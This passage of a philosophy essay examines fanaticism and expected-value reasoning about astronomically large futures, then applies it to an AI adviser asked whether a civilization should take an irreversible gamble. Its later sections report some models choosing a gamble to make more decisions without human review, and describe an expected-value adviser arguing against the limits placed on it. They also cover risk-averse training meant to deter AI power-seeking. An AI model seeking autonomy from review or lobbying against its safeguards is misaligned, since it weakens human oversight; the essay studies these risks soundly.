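The reply becomes much harder to answer if the future might be even larger. Tarsney points out that even one chance in a billion billion (10¹⁸) of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives makes survival worth 10³⁴ lives. The donor would then return to vitamin A only if Thorstad persuaded her that the chance was below about one in 10³⁹. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, defends spending on extinction risk against Thorstad's paper. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, the blogger suggests a one-in-a-trillion chance of a technology that doubles the number of happy minds with each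 fixed increase in energy, and then some chance of infinitely many happy minds.

This form of the reply is fanatical because it relies on the claim that, however small the credence, some future is large enough to make up for it. It doesn't show that a vast future is likely, or even as likely as winning a lottery. Each time a critic finds a reason to lower the probability, the defender can name a larger future, much as Pascal's mugger raises his offer.

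Thorstad calls this strategy the "nontrivial probability gambit". He invents a rival to the time of perils, the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Nobody should change their plans because of it, and Thorstad would give it a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰. Most specific stories about the distant future must be very improbable, because they exclude one another. The version of the time of perils that supports the largest estimates also requires all of the following to be true. Risk is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for perhaps a billion years without exception.

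Richard Yetter Chappell, who uses the reply Thorstad is attacking, answered in the comments that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad can't treat his starting probabilities as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. Chappell also notes that people sensibly insure their homes against fires they don't expect.

Chappell's answer is persuasive for a broad claim, such as that extinction risk will eventually become very low. Many different histories could make that true, so one chance in 14,000 doesn't seem too high. The answer is much weaker for a particular story about 10⁵² digital lives, where a guess of one in 10¹⁵ is about as well supported as one in 10³⁰. Thorstad adds that defenders use the same argument repeatedly, to answer doubts about the size of the population, then about moral duties, then about fanaticism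 itself. Each use multiplies the overall chance by another small probability, and the result can fall below even Monton's cut-off of 5 in 10¹⁶.

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, concludes that the broader case for prioritizing effects on the far future looks robust for people who are willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Under some plausible assumptions about the world, however, the case depends heavily on those probabilities. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a spread of possible futures so extreme that their expected value is undefined. No real option would then be better than any other by expected value alone.

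### When ignorance favours the gamble

The donor may have a reason to choose the long shot even without relying on expected value. We saw that uncertainty about ancient Egypt can make a gamble stochastically dominant. Wilkinson used this to argue for fanaticism in principle. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) asks how much stochastic dominance requires of people given the uncertainty they actually have.

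*Background uncertainty* is uncertainty about value in the world that the present choice cannot affect, such as the lives of past people and animals or of beings on distant planets. Suppose someone can do nothing, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. By itself, neither option dominates. But suppose she cares about the total value in the world, including the background:

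1. Pick any total, *T*. If the gamble succeeds, it lifts the world to *T* whenever the background is up to two lives short of it.
2. If the gamble fails, it pulls the world below *T* whenever the background was at *T* or less than one life above it.
3. Success and failure are equally likely. The gamble therefore makes a total of at least *T* more likely if the background is more likely to fall in the two-life band below *T* than in the one-life band above it.
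4. The lower band is twice as wide. It is therefore the more likely one as long as the curve describing her uncertainty never rises or falls by more than a factor of two within three lives.
5. If this is true for every *T*, the gamble dominates.

A person who is uncertain about billions of lives easily meets the condition in step 4 near the middle of the curve. She meets it everywhere only if the tails do not thin out too fast. Tarsney defends this assumption by arguing that a person who rejected it would have to become ever more confident about the difference between almost identical hypotheses, such as that the universe contains 18,946,867,974,835 units of suffering and that it contains one more. Anyone who gives any credence to a heavy-tailed curve also has overall uncertainty with heavy tails.

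Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty of this kind, any option with a higher expected value dominates its rival, provided that each option has finitely many possible payoffs of its own. This holds even if the background has no expected value, so the argument can still work in some cases where adding up the value of the whole world fails.

### Why a larger prize stops helping

Tarsney also proves that for any given background, some chances are too small to produce dominance, however large the prize. In the table, the gamble still has a 50% chance of causing one death, but it now has a smaller chance of saving more people, and otherwise does nothing. The assumed background uncertainty is very modest, with a 95% chance that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value.

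| Lives saved if it works | Chance needed for a higher expected value than doing nothing | Chance needed to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 0.43% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |
| 10⁵² | 5 in 10⁵³ | 0.30% |

For small prizes, dominance requires almost exactly what expected value does. Once the prize is much larger than the uncertainty, making it even larger has practically no effect. A prize of 2,000 lives already lifts the world past almost any total that the background might narrowly miss, so 10⁵² lives can do little more.

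The same reasoning gives a simple rule for choosing between a safe bet that saves *s* lives and a long shot with a chance *p* of saving an astronomical number. As in the argument about Egypt, the safe bet lifts the world to a total *T* only from a narrow band just below it, here *s* lives wide, while a successful long shot does so from anywhere below:

1. If *T* is the middle value of the background, the long shot has a chance of *p*/2 of lifting the world to *T*.
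2. Let *R* be the width of the range that contains the middle half of the probability. On average, each life's width within that range has a probability of 0.5/*R*, so the safe bet's band has a probability of about 0.5*s*/*R*.
3. The long shot therefore needs *p*/2 to be greater than about 0.5*s*/*R*, which means that *p* must be greater than about *s*/*R*.

The exact threshold depends on the shape of the curve, but Tarsney shows that it is usually within about a factor of two of *s*/*R*. If the safe bet saves ten lives and *R* is a billion lives, the long shot needs a chance of about one in 100 million.

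A donor with $3,500 saves one life by taking the safe bet. The same money has a 1.4 in 10¹³ chance of preventing extinction on the cautious figures, and a 3.5 in 10¹⁰ chance on Todd's. Tarsney allows for a one-in-100 chance that survival leads to a vast future, so the chances that the money secures such a future are 1.4 in 10¹⁵ and 3.5 in 10¹².

| Width of the background's middle half, in lives | Approximate threshold | Does biosecurity dominate on the cautious figures? | On Todd's? |
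|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁰ | no | no |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10¹⁴ | no | yes |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | yes | yes |

About 100 billion humans have lived so far, and we can hardly say whether their lives were good on average, so Tarsney thinks human history alone leaves us uncertain about the world's total value by the equivalent of billions of lives. Animals add far more uncertainty if they count at all. Tarsney finds that the cautious and optimistic estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but expects a careful analysis to favour preventing extinction. If so, even people who reject fanaticism should often choose this long shot, as long as they respect dominance and judge the world by its total value, counted impartially.

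One weak point in the argument is that the background must be independent of the bet. Much of our uncertainty about the value of past lives comes from not knowing which creatures are conscious and how much their experiences matter. The answers would also change the value of future lives, so this uncertainty affects both the background and the bet. Tarsney also has to assume that, if the universe is infinite, some acceptable way of comparing infinite worlds will preserve the result.

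### The office worker in a protective suit

Tarsney uses an everyday case to show the argument's limits. At any moment, there is a tiny chance that a person is carrying a new pathogen that would wipe out humanity if she passed it on. If survival is worth 10⁵² lives, maximizing expected value might require her to wear full protective equipment to work and never go to a restaurant again. Balfour's shopper, who had to choose a grocer by its effect on human survival, was in a similar position.

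Dominance doesn't require this of her if the reduction in risk is too small compared with what she gives up. The size of the future makes no difference once it is much larger than the background uncertainty. So there is a principled difference between funding pandemic defences and wearing the suit, although both have enormous expected value.

But the threshold falls as her uncertainty grows. Cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, and if her uncertainty rose from 10¹⁴ lives to 10⁴⁰, the threshold would fall by 26 orders of magnitude. She might then have to wear the suit after all. Tarsney accepts this kind of result, saying that if a gamble that looks absurd turns out to be dominant, we have discovered an unexpectedly strong argument for taking it. Someone who trusts her intuition about the suit more than her estimate of the universe's population may see the same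 result as a reason to doubt that the background should count.

### What permissivism permits

When neither option dominates, *Exceeding Expectations* allows a person to choose either. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022), a blog post on the paper, calls it absurd to leave such options unranked. Without background uncertainty, the theory wouldn't even rank a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people above a 51% chance of saving ten.

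Tarsney's later permissivism adds constraints on how a person's choices fit together. A rational person may maximize the expectation of any bounded utility function that rises with value, or leave some pairs of options unranked. She cannot rationally be a complete fanatic, because she would fall into the trap with the blue and green coins. She also cannot rationally accept the fully general ban on fanaticism, because her preferences would be circular.

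Leaving options unranked can seem dangerous. Suppose a government can either fund a network of clinics today or wait a year and choose between pandemic defences and the same network with one fewer nurse. It has no preference between the clinics and the defences, and losing one nurse doesn't change that. It might therefore wait, choose the smaller network, and end up worse off than if it had funded the full network today.

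Tarsney avoids this by treating preferences as intentions. On this view, to prefer one option to another is to intend not to choose the second when both are available. A rational government must not intend a series of choices that another available series dominates. It may therefore turn down the clinics today only if it intends to choose the defences next year.

These rules allow a wide range of attitudes to risk. A person can follow expected value in any finite list of choices, as long as she would stop following it at some point if the prizes kept growing. Her utility could rise linearly with the number of blissful lives until that number was too large for anyone to write down, and only then level off. She can also be very cautious about large prizes.

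Permissivists have to reject Anteriority, the principle that only each individual's own chances matter, and the common judgement that it is irrational to trade a very good future for a one-in-a-googol chance of a better one. Some philosophers will insist that a rational person must be able to rank any two options. Tarsney also acknowledges the worry that permissivism permits too much and gives too little guidance.

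Tarsney's answer is that background uncertainty removes much of this freedom in practice. That works fairly well for the donor, who is giving up one life while uncertain about perhaps 10¹⁴, but not for a civilization deciding whether to stake a guaranteed future of 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. If the civilization has the same background uncertainty, its stake is far larger than that uncertainty, so no long shot can dominate the safe future. Dominance would require the googol gamble only if the civilization were uncertain by more than about 5 × 10¹¹⁶ lives. But the safe future doesn't dominate the gamble either, because only the gamble offers a chance of the larger prize. Under permissivism, the civilization may therefore keep its future, but gambling it away wouldn't necessarily be irrational.

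## An AI adviser asked whether to stake the future

A civilization that may rationally answer either way might still ask an AI system for advice. Suppose it has a secure future, whose value we set at 1. It can exchange this for a gamble that has one chance in 10³⁰ of producing a future worth 10⁴⁰ and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The table shows what each rule recommends if these figures are right.

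| Rule | Secure future | Gamble | Advice | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 10¹⁰ | accept | a chance below one in 10⁴⁰ |
| Bounded utility, *v*/(1 + *v*) | 0.5 | 10⁻³⁰ | refuse | a chance above 50% |
| Cut-off at one in a billion | 1 | 0 | refuse | a chance above one in a billion |
| Risk weighting, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | refuse | a prize above 10⁶⁰ |
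| Permissivism | unranked | unranked | either | very large background uncertainty |

Risk weighting gives the adviser the least secure reason to refuse. If the prize grew to 10⁷⁰, the gamble's risk-weighted value would be 10¹⁰, and an adviser using this rule would accept it as readily as one maximizing expected value would accept the original.

Whether an adviser with bounded utility refuses the gamble depends on where the designer puts the ceiling. A designer worried about timidity might choose a unit worth 10³⁵ secure futures, so that the utility curve stayed almost straight across all familiar choices. The secure future would then have a utility of 10⁻³⁵ and the gamble about 10⁻³⁰, so the adviser would accept the gamble.

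Permissivism gives the civilization no guidance unless one option stochastically dominates the other. Tarsney's approximate rule implies that the gamble would dominate only if the civilization's background uncertainty were about 10³⁰ times as large as its secure future. If that future contains 5 × 10¹⁶ lives, the uncertainty would have to span about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives.

The advice to accept also depends on a probability that nobody could measure. Records of past events can't show whether the chance is one in 10³⁰ or one in 10⁵⁰, and at one in 10⁵⁰ the gamble would be worth only 10⁻¹⁰. But an adviser that found the two estimates equally credible would average them to about one in 2 × 10³⁰ and still accept, because the lower estimate adds almost nothing to the average.

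### How an adviser could come to recommend the gamble

The simplest way for the adviser to end up accepting the proposal is to follow its instructions exactly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model to estimate a probability, calculate each choice's expected value and pick the higher one. In one worked example, a model can pay 50 or face a 20% risk of losing 300. The expected loss is 60, so it should pay. This is sensible guidance for ordinary decisions, but a system that applied it literally to the civilization's proposal would compare 10¹⁰ with 1 and accept.

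An adviser could also reach fanaticism by trusting a formal argument more than the intuition against its conclusion. Suppose it is 95% confident in each of four premises that together imply fanaticism, and treats its doubts about them as independent. It should then be at least 81% confident in fanaticism. Someone who is sure that the gamble is wrong can use the same proof in reverse to conclude that at least one premise is false. Both arguments are valid, so the adviser's answer depends on how much weight it gives to judgements about particular cases.

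A third route is to give in to a mugger. The person who brings the proposal may have chosen the prize after learning how the adviser makes decisions. If the adviser squares probabilities, he can promise 10⁷⁰ instead of 10⁴⁰. If it ignores probabilities below a cut-off, he can look for an argument that the chance is slightly higher than that. If many governments consult copies of the same model, an argument that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

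Finally, an adviser might recommend the gamble because its user would take it. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, a series of reports on what attitudes to risk AI agents should have, warns that a system could become reckless because its designers calibrated it to a reckless user, and that nobody may then be accountable for the harm. Most people are at least moderately cautious, so matching the user's attitude to risk would usually be safe, but it would not protect against a leader who liked double-or-nothing bets.

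### Averaging over the rules

A thoughtful adviser might be unsure which rule is correct and try to give each one some weight. This sounds cautious, but it can make the adviser a fanatic. Under Harsanyi's theorem, which Beckstead and Thomas apply to moral uncertainty, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' own. If the adviser gives a weight of *c* to unlimited value and the rest to the bounded curve, its own utility function is:

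*u* = *c* × *v* + (1 − *c*) × *v*/(1 + *v*)

If *c* is one in a million, the secure future has a utility of about 0.5, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁰, or 10,000. The adviser therefore accepts the gamble, despite being almost certain that the bounded theory is right. To refuse, it would need to give unlimited value a weight below about one in 20 billion, and even then it would accept if the prize were large enough.

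The result for this gamble depends on how the adviser compares the two theories. The formula makes them agree about small amounts of value. The adviser could instead make them agree about the prize, by dividing the unlimited theory's values by 10⁴⁰ so that the prize has a utility of about 1 on both. With *c* at one in a million, it then refuses, because the gamble's expected utility is only about 10⁻³⁰. But if it keeps this scale, it will accept once the prize exceeds about 5 × 10⁷⁵. Beckstead and Thomas therefore don't have to say how to compare theories, since any fixed weight above zero on the unlimited theory will make the adviser accept the gamble for some finite prize. An adviser could avoid this by choosing a new scale for each decision, but adding a third option could then change how it ranks the other two.

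The theorem assumes that every theory under consideration maximizes expected utility, which theories that use a cut-off or risk weighting do not. It also assumes that the theories agree that larger payoffs are better, since a theory on which the prize is terrible could cancel out one on which it is wonderful. Beckstead and Thomas note that the theorem's ban on going against a unanimous verdict is most plausible when the probabilities of the outcomes don't depend on which theory is true.

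Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, tries to extend the conclusion to cut-offs. The argument uses deals that pay only if a particular theory is correct. Suppose someone is evenly divided between bounded and unbounded value:

1. Deal A pays 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
2. Deal B pays 10 billion units if value is unbounded. It seems better than A, because it offers far more at the same odds.
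3. Deal C offers a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if value is unbounded. For a fanatic, it is better than B, and both deals pay only if value is unbounded.
4. By transitivity, C is better than A.

The blogger then adds deals that yield value only if it is right to ignore small risks, and argues that C beats those too. In a comment on the post, Michael O'Connor objected that the argument treats value as countable, like apples, and measured in the same units on every theory. The blogger replied that the argument needs only some pair of cases in which an outcome on one theory is clearly better than an outcome on the other, not a common unit. That is a weaker assumption, but step 2 still compares 50,000 units on one theory with 10 billion on another. Someone who thinks the theories have no common scale can reject that step and so avoid the conclusion.

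An adviser could also follow only the theory it finds most likely, an approach that Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman call My Favourite Theory. This would often prevent the gamble, but the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the adviser gives 40% of its confidence to expected value and 20% each to bounded utility, a cut-off and risk weighting. Expected value is then its favourite, so the adviser recommends the gamble despite being 60% confident that this is the wrong advice. If it treated the three cautious theories as versions of one, it would advise against the gamble. A vote weighted by the adviser's confidence in each theory would avoid this problem here, with 60% against the gamble. But a vote ignores how much is at stake according to each theory, and with three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle.

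### How language models respond to gambles

Language models already give advice about risk, and researchers have begun to measure their attitudes to it. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which had no stated use, and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They estimated the guaranteed amount at which each model was indifferent. For OpenAI's full-sized models, it rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral in this test.

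Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models give steadier answers because they increasingly calculate expected value. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt let them reason before answering, which fits this explanation. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure option and 3% of those that had a lower one. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, took 83% and 54%.

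Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the trend. It was more cautious than the other leading models, especially when choosing for people. It was indifferent at 9.10 tokens when it played for itself and at 7.98 when it chose for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol was indifferent at 9.50 in both cases. The leading models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. When the gamble's expected value increased from $10 to $10 million, Opus 5's discount for risk grew from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's grew from nothing to about 8%. This is mildly reassuring, but a discount of that size would not change a choice between 10¹⁰ and 1.

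One scenario was closer to a question about the future of AI. A model could choose either a guaranteed share of decisions to make without human review or an even chance of making 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions alone. In sample answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and chose it over a guaranteed 34. Opus 5 turned the gamble down even for a guaranteed 14, on the grounds that it should not try to maximize its own autonomy. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reveal how it decided.

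Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk. They regard this as a trade-off, because such training can also discourage valuable risks.

The St Petersburg game is a harder test because its expected value is infinite. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a version in which the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each toss. It asked each model 10 times at a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable and 30 times at one that allows more variation.

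| Version of the game | Result at the repeatable setting | Result at the varied setting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 of 28 gave a finite price, median $20 | 26 of 28, median $10 |
| At most 20 tosses | 25 of 28 followed the expected value, $21 | 26 of 28 |
| $10,000 to spend on 100 games | 15 of 28 offered the maximum, $100 a game | 13 of 28 |
| Original, after calculating expected value | 23 of 28 gave a finite price, median $10 | 23 of 28, median $20 |

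Most models don't behave like fanatics in the original game, even after calculating its expected value, but their caution is inconsistent. Many offered more for the version with at most 20 tosses, using its finite expected value as the price, although it never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less. In another version, Huang and colleagues told the models that they had $100 or $10,000, and 13 of the 28 either offered practically all of it for one game or named an infinite price, even though half of all games pay just $2.

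This is only indirect evidence about the civilization's proposal. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds and left very small chances of extreme payoffs to later work. The St Petersburg game does include such chances, since the first heads comes on toss 100 about once in 10³⁰ games, but a player who ignores them still wins something. Neither team offered models a bet that pays only on an outcome that unlikely, or a mugger's promise, and there seem to be no direct tests of either so far. A modest bid in a famous puzzle doesn't show that a model would refuse an unfamiliar wager with the same structure.

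### Whether an AI could judge the premises

An AI adviser might be excellent at mathematics and still be a poor judge of fanaticism. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and decision theory, worries about this kind of gap. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with Dai, asks whether leading AI systems' wisdom will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. It also asks whether we need an account of how philosophy works before we can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Dai thinks people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does.

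A computer can check that Anteriority and a few other premises together imply fanaticism, but it can't check whether Anteriority is true. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but they have no answer key for whether a civilization should prefer many separate gains to one enormous gain.

The civilization couldn't find the answer through experience either. If it took the gamble and lost, the loss would not show that the advice had been bad, because the fanatic also expected to lose. If it refused, it would never learn what the prize would have been like.

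Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, noting that philosophy could advance quickly because it needs no laboratory, and that very capable AIs might find ways to build philosophically competent ones. It also argues that AIs can plausibly imitate whatever gives people philosophical knowledge. These are good reasons to think that AI could become wise, but not that it will become wise before someone asks it about an irreversible bet. Imitating people also helps less where they disagree. An AI that had learned from Wilkinson and Barrett would know excellent arguments on both sides, but would still have to decide which to trust.

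### Making the adviser averse to risk

Developers could try to build caution into the system itself. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to be averse to risk with their own resources, so that an AI with bad goals would prefer a modest salary to an attempt to seize power. Its suggested utility function for an AI with *w* dollars is:

*u* = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

The AI's utility never reaches 1, however much it owns. If a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, its expected utility is at most 0.5. A 51% chance of receiving a $394 salary is slightly better, so the AI would choose the salary even if a successful rebellion would give it the whole universe.

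The same function gives great weight to tiny risks of loss. Suppose an AI with $10,000 faces a one-in-10³⁰ chance of losing all of it. Its utility is so close to its maximum that it would pay about $3,100 to remove that risk. A civilization that applied such a function to its own future would refuse the gamble, but it might also spend nearly a third of its resources guarding against a danger that will almost certainly never occur.

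Training can produce some of this caution. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on gambles with astronomically large ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safer option in about 2% of the astronomical cases. After the most effective training, it did so in about 70%, which is still far too few to rely on. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author was unsure whether such training would work reliably on superintelligent systems, but thought the chance was high enough to be worth pursuing.

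In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make caution part of a model's character. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to act as if the description were always in front of them. In the two Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time, but more weakly to choices about saving lives and another person's money. One of these models was too cautious in every test where it should have taken a favourable gamble close to the point of indifference. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more, which is a worrying side effect in an adviser on the distant future.

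The weaker transfer to lives matters most here, because an AI may be very cautious about its own money and still think that a civilization should maximize the expected number of good lives. Forethought's proposal protects people from an AI that might gamble for its own ends, but it does not settle what an honest and well-meaning AI should say when people ask whether to stake their future.

### Choosing less than the maximum

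A quantilizer, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor, limits how hard a system searches for the best option. It starts with a range of plans that people might ordinarily suggest, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the best few per cent. If it picks from the best 1%, it is at most 100 times as likely to choose any given plan as it would be if it picked from the whole range. Suppose one in a billion of those plans recommends the civilization's gamble. A maximizer would choose that plan every time, while the quantilizer would choose it with a probability of at most one in 10 million.

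This protection weakens if people consult the quantilizer often. After 10 million independent consultations, the chance that it has recommended the gamble at least once could be as high as 63%. The protection also depends on the starting plans. If 1% of them already included the gamble, and the quantilizer ranked plans by expected value, those plans would fill the top 1% and it would always choose the gamble. The drawback of this protection is that the quantilizer is as unlikely to choose a brilliant, safe plan as a mad one if hardly anyone would think of either.

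### Limits, delay and the fanatic's reply

A society could instead limit how much it stakes, whatever its adviser says. If it can divide the gamble, so that staking 1% of its resources gives 1% of the chance of success that staking everything would, it could stake that much and keep the rest. It would also need to limit its total stakes, since many small ones can still use up nearly everything. The limit would have to cover everything a project puts at risk as well as the resources it uses, because even a small experiment might endanger everyone. If the gamble is all or nothing, such a limit forbids it.

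Delaying any irreversible bet would give people time to check the figures, consult other advisers and find out whether someone had chosen the prize to exploit them. A civilization with hundreds of millions of years ahead of it could spend a thousand years on this and lose very little of its secure future. But delay helps only if people use the time to learn something or change their minds. If the checks confirmed the figures and people still maximized expected value, they would take the gamble anyway.

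A fanatic can reply that both safeguards give up enormous expected value. If the society stakes only 1%, the chance of winning falls to one in 10³² and the gamble is worth 10⁸ instead of 10¹⁰. The limit sacrifices 9.9 billion units to protect 0.99 of a unit. Delay also loses expected value. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the offer will lapse while people think about it, waiting loses 10,000 units in expectation. A review that led them to refuse could save at most the secure future, which is worth 1 unit. On these figures, the fanatic should wait only if the review might improve the odds of winning.

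The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the rule the safeguards are meant to restrain. Someone who accepts any of the refusals in the table need not count the forgone 9.9 billion units as a loss. Someone who is undecided has a further reason to wait, because they can usually accept later, but a lost gamble can't be undone. That reason is weaker if the offer really will expire, since refusing would then be irreversible too.

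An adviser that maximized expected value would also have a reason to argue against the safeguards. If its arguments had a one-in-a-million chance of persuading people to lift the limit and take the gamble, it would value making them as much as 10,000 secure futures. People would therefore need to set the limits before asking for advice, and to require more than the adviser's own calculation before changing them. That requirement would also slow them down if they were offered a 90% chance of the larger future, which would be worth accepting under every rule in the table that gives a definite answer.
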